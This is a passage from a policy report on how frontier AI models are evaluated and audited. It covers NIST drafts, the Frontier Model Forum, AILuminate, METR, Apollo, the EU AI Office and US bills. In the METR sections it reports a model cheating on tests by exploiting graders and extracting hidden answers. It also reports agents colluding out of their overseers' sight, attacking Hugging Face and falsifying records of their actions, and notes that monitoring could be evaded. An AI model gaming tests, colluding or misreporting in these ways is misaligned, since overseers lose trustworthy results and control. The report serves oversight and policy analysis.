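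In its draft, NIST plans a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives, with no focus on specific testing methods. Following the framework could show that a developer had planned and carried out its tests sensibly, but not that the model had met a common pass mark. A law or contract that relied on the framework would have to set that mark itself.

At the end of July 2026, more than a year after NIST launched its page on zero drafts, the testing draft was still an outline. The documentation draft was further along. NIST published its outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), in September 2025 and a full draft in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September 2026.

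Industry had already influenced the discussion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the documentation outline's exemptions for security, privacy and proprietary information, and urged NIST to be less prescriptive. Such exemptions can be justified, but they also let developers withhold embarrassing facts. Outsiders can read this lobbying because comments on zero drafts become part of the public record, but they are less likely to see what the same companies say in a task group.

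### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, and the Forum's executive director named these six companies as members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). According to its *Our mission*, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations, and does not lobby.

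To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This definition admits developers slightly behind the leader, but the requirement to develop or deploy such models excludes universities, private evaluators and civil society groups, whatever their expertise.

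Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue as $2 million in FY 2024 and $3 million in FY 2025. The report also lists a six-person board, with one representative from each member company. Four of the six have job titles in policy or external affairs.

The Frontier Model Forum was originally meant to give outsiders a larger role. In its founding announcement, *Our purpose*, the companies promised an advisory board with varied backgrounds and perspectives to help guide the Forum's strategy. In 2024 the Forum still promised an advisory board, which would include people from universities and civil society. By September 2026 the Forum's description of its governance mentioned only the executive director and the board of member companies.

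The Forum's papers on evaluating models classify biological safety tests, describe early best practices and explain how to assess dangerous capabilities. A March 2025 paper divides the results of biological tests into three tiers: information developers would release to everyone, information they would share only with trusted experts and information they would keep private. Some secrecy is sensible, but the developers decide which tier a damaging result belongs in.

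Another paper, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus among companies on a biological safety threshold, beyond which a model may need more testing or stronger safeguards. The government network's agreed principles contain no such threshold, though the companies were setting theirs only for themselves.

The Forum also pays for outside work through the $12 million AI Safety Fund. The only AI developers backing the fund are the Forum's four founding members. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the non-profit SecureBio asks models 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. The questions include original photographs and microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test.

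The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, used to manage the fund. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The developers' association now manages grants for research that may expose weaknesses in its members' models. The Virology Capabilities Test shows that developers' money can pay for a serious test, but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to avoid offending the members.

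### What the Forum keeps private

In March 2025 all the member companies signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* presents it as the result of a year's work with the members' experts and lawyers. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a new way to bypass a model's safeguards
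- threats, such as evidence that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, cyber-attacks and the ability of models to act on their own

An attack that works on one company's chatbot may work on a competitor's, so the first company to discover it can warn the others before criminals try it elsewhere. Competitors need rules for such exchanges because sharing too much could expose trade secrets or break antitrust law.

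The evidence that sharing safety information through the Frontier Model Forum works comes from the Forum itself. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their systems safer. It did not give the number of warnings, name an affected model or describe a fix. Secrecy about an unfixed weakness is reasonable, but the Forum could publish an annual count of warnings, or describe an old case after everyone had fixed the problem, without helping an attacker.

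The Forum's founding mandate also included sharing information with governments. In 2026 it was still planning further channels for this, "as needed". In a May paper, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a company might voluntarily brief a regulator on a new capability or on early results from its own red teaming, with both sides agreeing what would be useful to share. The regulator might not know what to ask for, since the company would know about any problem first.

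The Forum influences how others test models and lets its members warn each other, but it does not give customers independent test results. None of the publications in its annual report is an evaluation of a named member's model.

### AILuminate, step by step

MLCommons publishes results for named products. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that MLCommons had used its new AILuminate benchmark to test more than a dozen popular models. In June 2026, MLCommons still described its main safety test as version 1.0, with results in English and French.

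AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer, not the most dangerous thing its model can do. MLCommons' working group, which includes employees of AI companies, first defined 12 hazards, listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*:

- **Physical hazards:** child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, sex-related crimes, suicide and self-harm, and violent crimes.
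- **Non-physical hazards:** defamation, hate, infringement of intellectual property, non-violent crimes and breaches of privacy.
- **Contextual hazards:** sexual content, and unqualified advice on specialist subjects such as medicine or law.

Several outside suppliers then wrote more than 24,000 prompts in each language, asking for harmful things as an ordinary malicious or vulnerable user might. MLCommons releases half for practice and keeps the other 12,000 hidden for the official test, with 1,000 for each hazard. The two halves are similar enough that a system should score about the same on both, unless its developer has trained it on the practice prompts.

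In the official test, a cloud service sends the hidden prompts to the system one at a time, so MLCommons doesn't need the developer's code. MLCommons tests a fixed configuration, including any filters around the model, and considers it a new system if even the standing instructions change. A group of language models, each adapted for the task, then judges whether the answers violate the written standard. MLCommons keeps this automated evaluator private and does not share its training data, even with members. It tuned the evaluator mainly to avoid passing harmful answers, so the evaluator sometimes marks harmless ones as violations.

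In the final step, MLCommons grades the system by comparing its share of violating answers with that of a reference model, a composite of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table shows the rule, using an invented example in which the reference model gives 120 violating answers to the 12,000 prompts, or 1 per cent.

| Grade | Violating answers | In the example |
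|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 per cent of all answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 59 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 360 |

Only "Excellent" has an absolute standard. The other grades depend on how safe the reference model is, so a system could drop from "Good" to "Fair" without changing if MLCommons adopted a safer reference. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "Good" in one answer as a competitive level of safety and in another as the minimum acceptable level, so buyers could reasonably draw different conclusions about what the grade means.

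The MLCommons benchmark also tests only one answer per prompt, so it doesn't measure whether a determined user could persuade a chatbot to give a harmful answer over many messages. It doesn't measure usefulness either, so a system that refused every request could get the top grade. MLCommons acknowledges both limitations and warns that the scores are substantially uncertain.

### Who may publish a grade

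A developer can practise before asking for an official grade. MLCommons offers four versions of the test, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* compares:

| Version | Prompts | Evaluator | Publishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000 hidden | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

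Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, anyone may cite an official grade that MLCommons has published if they give the language, version, system and retrieval date. The guidelines prohibit publishing any other AILuminate result or comparing AILuminate scores with results from other benchmarks.

These rules stop companies from advertising a flattering score on a practice test. But they also stop a researcher or journalist from publishing a bad score, even if the developer never asks for an official grade. A company can improve its system in private, which is a good use of a safety test, and then apply for an official grade when it expects to do well. The public sees that grade without knowing how many attempts came before it.

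For the launch, MLCommons chose the companies of greatest public interest and worked with each to select one advanced model and one cheaper or more accessible model, so companies had some influence over which of their models were included. MLCommons also offered sponsors the chance to appear in the public results.

### Developers as authors of their own tests

An obvious criticism of all three consortia is that members will write tests they can pass, and the rules give it some support. NIST's planned testing standard lets organisations set their own requirements, and the Forum's members are defining the biological threshold at which they should do more. Users of MLCommons' AILuminate can practise before the result counts.

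The results at AILuminate's launch were less convenient for the companies. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the highest grade went to two of Anthropic's Claude models, which got Very Good, so no system got Excellent. OpenAI's GPT-4o got only Good. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the same grade, below Google's much smaller Gemma 2. These results suggest that the companies did not simply want a test that made their best products look excellent.

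Of these examples, those named grades come closest to a consortium publishing something damaging to a participant. The damage was small, because a company can still advertise a grade of "Good", especially when MLCommons describes it as competitive. NIST's consortium and the Forum face less of a test of their independence because NIST's does not evaluate commercial products and the Forum mainly publishes guidance.

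Defenders of industry membership reply that only developers have the knowledge and systems to build useful tests. This argument is most persuasive for the Forum's exchange of vulnerabilities, because a developer sees attacks on its own products that outsiders may never hear about, and its engineers know how the safeguards work. Developers can also tell whether a proposed test is too easy for models they have not yet released.

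The argument for involving developers is weaker when it comes to writing the questions. SecureBio built the virology test from outside the companies, and outside suppliers wrote the prompts for AILuminate, which MLCommons can run without seeing a system's code. Developers should therefore have a say in whether a test works technically, but this does not mean they should set the pass mark or control publication.

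MLCommons argues in its defence that its directors and officers have a legal duty to the organisation, that it develops tests openly, and that companies have little long-term incentive to cheat. The legal duty and the open process are useful protections. The incentive argument is less convincing, because MLCommons wants buyers to use the grades, which makes a better grade worth money, and because it hides half the prompts to prevent gaming.

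MLCommons's publication rules limit what buyers can learn from its newer work on jailbreaks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good on AILuminate in ordinary use, but that safety fell in every model tested against jailbreaks. MLCommons released the jailbreak benchmark as a draft, version 0.5. Under its policy for unfinished benchmarks, it concentrated on open-weight models and removed their names. The policy applies whether the results are good or bad, and an immature test could damage a company unfairly. For now, though, buyers can look up which chatbots behave well under normal conditions, but not which models in the draft report were vulnerable to jailbreaks.

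## Private evaluators and auditors

Developers help run the consortia that write shared tests, but private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are separate from the developers. These evaluators still depend on developers for access to models and, in Apollo's case, for fees. They have usually tested nearly finished models at the developer's invitation. In 2026 some developers let them work inside the company for longer, and lawmakers took up proposals for formal outside audits.

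### METR

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in late 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its early pre-deployment tests with Anthropic and OpenAI were pilots, with no formal arrangement or commitment to give METR access.

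Donations pay for almost all of METR's work. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times what Congress allocated to the American testing center for the year.

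METR takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Featured Research*, accepts no compensation for assessing risks. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described it as open to donations from the companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and they gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

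AI companies give METR free use of their models, both for general research and for particular evaluations. METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits during one six-day investigation. A developer that disliked a report could not cut METR's salaries, but it could withdraw the credits or decline to share its next model.

METR depends heavily on this cooperation. Developers were involved in 19 of the 22 risk assessments it lists from March 2023 to September 2026. The other three covered Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Like the American center, METR can test a model without permission mainly when anyone can download it.

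Even so, METR has published criticism of a company that gives it access. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR reviewed both the argument and the redactions in the public version. Two months later, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

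Anthropic did not end the relationship, and METR reviewed the same section of the company's next risk report in November. This is only one disagreement with one developer, but it is better evidence of independence than a written policy, because METR risked losing the relationship.

Developers also have to trust METR with their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that even most colleagues cannot see. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

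### Apollo Research and paid testing

Apollo Research started in mid-2023, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). It specialises in studying scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its early funding was philanthropic. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records one grant of $2,178,700.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research charges for its work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants and investments from organisations whose models it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer away from that developer's evaluation.

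Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but has a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its testing to outgrow what a non-profit could meet. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round. To protect its mission from investors, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors independent of the company and its funders. These directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first independent director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

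Apollo is also building a separate product business, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. It wants to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, which may include companies whose models it tests. Apollo published its conflict-of-interest rules two months before it announced the business, and the rules do not mention product sales. An evaluator that hopes to sell monitoring software to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if no evaluation fee depends on the result.

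Apollo Research publishes short accounts of what it tested and found. Its *Scheming research* lists tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from summer 2026, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it was compared with. This judgment is relative, so it would be less reassuring if those models were already risky.

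Other testers are ordinary commercial contractors. One of them, the security company Irregular, ran misconfigured tests that were involved in incidents in 2026. A contractor's mistake can turn a test into a real attack, so whoever hires or accredits a tester needs to check its technical controls as well as its finances.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

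METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a version with its guardrails removed, and let METR read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up its agent software.

The model cheated too often for METR to get a clear result. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model put an exploit in its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

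The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The usual method, which counts a cheat as a failure, may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting a cheat as a success may overestimate the model, because it gives credit for work the model avoided. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a capable model, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

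METR called none of the figures robust. The prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so another team might have found a different rate. If a regulator had set a limit of 24 hours, the model would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two.

Although its own measurement failed, METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores that OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks.

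METR carried out the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it reports that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on anything else. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It does not name any change OpenAI made because of the findings.

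METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model's cheating and concealment and told METR about them, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It would worry more about a later model that seemed well behaved, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. No test of a finished model can settle whether it is well behaved or has learned to avoid detection. METR thought that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

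### Six days inside OpenAI

METR gained closer access to those systems a month later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Its main finding was that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI's test would score them.

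METR accepted no payment, and the investigators agreed with OpenAI beforehand on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. OpenAI had asked them to include one of these, which was whether the design of the test had contributed. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident itself.

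In July, METR had described what a thorough investigation of this kind would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the list, which makes a useful comparison with what METR got:

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
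| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the causes in training were out of scope |

METR did not have most of those transcripts at first. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. The additional visits and transcripts made the final report much fuller. But METR had no right to the second and third visits, and a less cooperative company could have stopped after the first.

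METR disclosed serious limits to its analysis. Most transcripts were very long, so the team had AI agents analyse them and checked only part of that analysis by hand. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. METR found that the analysing agents made mistakes and judged the attackers too charitably, and it could not rule out that they had lied. The attacking agents had also falsified some records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though METR found only small and obvious cases.

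OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to print at most 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the others. METR addressed these limits by stating on the report's first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This statement lets readers who trust METR distinguish omissions that matter from those that only protect trade secrets, and other evaluators could easily adopt the practice.

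OpenAI influenced this report more than the June one. METR edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, METR admitted that it worried its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission is still the clearest evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure to please a company whose money it refuses.

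OpenAI published its own account the same day, without showing it to METR first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes extensive changes:

- It is isolating tests more strictly from the internet and from its other systems.
- It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the stronger Astra models, this also covers other work with tools.
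- Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- New training should teach models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

OpenAI attributes these changes to the incident and to the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model, not to METR's findings. METR writes that its work partly informed OpenAI's report, so that work may also have influenced the response. But OpenAI had strong reasons to tighten its security regardless of what METR wrote.

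OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The August investigation could not test this because the safeguards were out of scope. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. This means a model could probably evade the monitoring in ways OpenAI had not known about, though it does not disprove OpenAI's claim about July.

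### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that evaluators who test only the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 12 September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for embedded evaluators as the first of three steps. The other two are industry coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies made these promises publicly and can withdraw them.

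The clearest result so far is a four-month pilot at OpenAI with six evaluators, which Apollo Research announced on 16 November. Their work covers training, evaluations and the use of models inside the company, and Apollo promises public reports that also explain the limits on what its team could see. The pilot is a much larger commitment than METR's six days in the summer, but OpenAI could decline to renew it when it ends.

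Since the pledge, METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and its home page lists an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research in October. Reviews and one-off assessments can be thorough, but they do not give METR a continuing place inside the company. METR had done similar work before the pledge, including three weeks spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, which it reported in March.

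More access could make an evaluator less independent. People who share an office with a developer's engineers for months will learn which questions to ask, but they may also start to see problems the way the engineers do. They will also know more secrets, which gives the developer more grounds to redact their findings. Apollo's promise to report on its own limits is a sensible response, and requiring evaluators to rotate between companies would also help. Apollo has a commercial interest in this debate, because it charges for its time and embedded work is a bigger job than a short test.

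Even ordinary access has no agreed minimum. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

### From invited tester to required auditor

An evaluator measures what a model does, while an auditor checks a company against a standard, which may be a law or the company's own promises. Frontier developers have written down many promises, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found most of them hard to check.

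Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor could rarely show that a company had breached a commitment worded this way. The scores cover only written policies, so a company with a vague policy might still behave well.

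These policies already have some legal force in California, where SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish them and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. An audit that documented one could give the state evidence for a fine. However, a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its policy.

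In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Taking part would be voluntary. Developers certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. A developer that failed or declined certification could still release its models, but it would not have this protection.

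Ball would have certifiers examine the whole company, not just one model. He points out that developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for a particular version would soon be out of date. Certifiers could also see how a company tests the models it uses only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

Two California bills deal with different parts of such a system. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's plan. The state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, and certified developers would gain a defence in some civil lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law required, and would let people report auditors' misconduct to the agency. Neither version would have forced a developer to undergo an audit, and AB 1405 set no penalty for a developer that did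 badly in one.

Illinois's SB 315 takes a more direct approach, requiring annual audits starting in 2028. Outsiders could compare successive reports to see whether a company had fixed earlier faults. But requiring a company to undergo an audit is weaker than requiring it to pass. The effect on a developer depends on whether a bad report is published, or leads to a fine or an order to make changes.

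The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. The Associated Press reported that the accord Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so an adverse audit would carry no legal penalty, but it could still embarrass a company or alarm any investors who saw it.

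The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, campaigns for independent audits of frontier developers. It proposes several levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor could examine. These levels would help readers who now have to work out from footnotes whether an evaluator spent a few days with a finished model or months inside the company.

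### Who chooses the auditor

A legal duty to give auditors access would solve some of the problems METR and Apollo have had. A developer could no longer withhold its most worrying model from outsiders, and an auditor could plan repeat visits without waiting for an invitation. The law could also limit redactions to trade secrets and dangerous details, which would end the power OpenAI had in June to block METR's conclusions about risk.

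If developers choose and pay their own auditors, they can choose lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies whose debt they rate, are a well-known example of this problem. Ball's plan has the same weakness because he wants certifiers to compete on cost and on how they check compliance. Competition might improve their methods, but it might also make certificates easier to get.

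Ball proposes that the government oversee the certifiers, with safeguards against what he calls a "race to the bottom". This could work if the overseer knew enough to recognise a lax audit. The American testing center is the obvious candidate, and the broader draft bill in Congress would have it license auditors. But the center has a small budget and could not stop the White House from halting its reports.

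Accreditation creates a similar problem, because developers would probably help write the rules on who may audit them. As with the consortia's tests, developers could advise on the technical content without voting on who gets a licence. A government accreditor would keep that vote away from the industry but expose auditors to political pressure.

Apollo's rules offer some protection against lenient auditing by prohibiting fees that depend on the result, but a disappointed client can still give its next contract to someone else. METR avoids this problem by taking no fees, but donors may not want to pay for every developer's annual audit, and the supply of qualified people is also limited. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising already constrained its hiring because AI companies pay so much.

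A regulator could charge all developers a levy and assign an auditor to each one, so that developers would pay for audits without choosing the auditor. The auditor would still need the developer's help to understand its systems, but it would not lose the work by writing a critical report. METR's admission that it had future investigations in mind when it made some drafting and redaction decisions for the Hugging Face report suggests why this matters. Much of the pressure to protect future work would remain if a company had to give an investigator access but could pick a different one the next year.

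## Evaluation tied to release decisions: the EU AI Office and the American bills

A regulator that assigned evaluators and acted on their findings would need legal power over developers. The European Commission has had such power since 2 August 2026. It can demand information about general-purpose AI models, require developers to open the models for testing, restrict the models' sale in the European Union and impose fines. Members of the US Congress have proposed several systems, including one in which a developer would usually have to carry out the evaluator's recommendations before releasing a model.

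### The European procedure

The Commission uses its powers through the European AI Office. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must themselves test any model with "systemic risk", reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer that meets these duties can release its model without the Office's approval, but the Office can intervene later.

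| Article of the AI Act | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Warning about a model | Scientific panel |
| 91 | Demand for documents and other information | Commission |
| 92 | Evaluation of the model | AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints |
| 93 | Request to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Commission |
| 101 | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission |

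The Commission selects the independent experts on the scientific panel. The panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give its reasons. The alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to act, so the panel's role is advisory, much like that of the national institutes.

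The Office may test a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. In both cases, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

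Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to do the testing. The Commission picks the tester and the developer has to provide access, so the tester does not need the developer's invitation. This removes much of the pressure that METR described after its work at OpenAI.

If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

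The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. An American company that withheld such a model from the Office at the US government's request would risk a fine, whereas it could refuse the British institute without breaking any law. But most of the Commission's powers help only once a model is on the market. They would do little about an open-weight model, because a recall cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

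In May 2024, the Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only one of the five original units was devoted to AI safety, which meant that far fewer than 140 people could test a frontier model. The Office's power to hire outsiders is therefore important.

The enforcement powers were only four months old in December 2026, too new to judge. Much of the early work may also not be public, because the Act allows informal talks before each formal step and does not require the Commission to announce its requests for information.

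### Review before release by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would require a government evaluation of covered models before their release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, describes the main provisions. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned release.

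The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to assess whether the model could enable serious cyber-attacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

The 30-day deadline protects companies from indefinite delays. It also means that the NSA's advice has less force when the agency is short of staff, and none when it is overwhelmed. If the 30 days began before the developer had handed over everything the NSA needed, the developer could benefit from its own delay.

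Gottheimer wants to use the NSA because, he argues, private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He told New Jersey 101.5 that the aim was to make sure the country could release AI safely, not to stop it (*NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). The NSA knows more about cyber-attacks than a standards agency does. But it also carries out hacking operations, so foreign customers may wonder whether it would tell a developer about every weakness it found. It would probably classify much of its reasoning too.

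The bill's biggest gap is that its review starts when a company prepares to release a model. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so such a review would have come too late or never happened.

### Audits and emergency orders

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed continuing audits rather than a review of each model in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says that the American testing center would license private "independent verification organizations". Every frontier model developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to check whether the developer followed its own safety policy and whether that policy was good enough.

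Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues then turned the frontier-model part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack. One sponsor cited the attack as a reason for the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

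The bill's duties increase with the size of the company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists three levels:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety policy and undergo an annual audit of whether it follows that policy.
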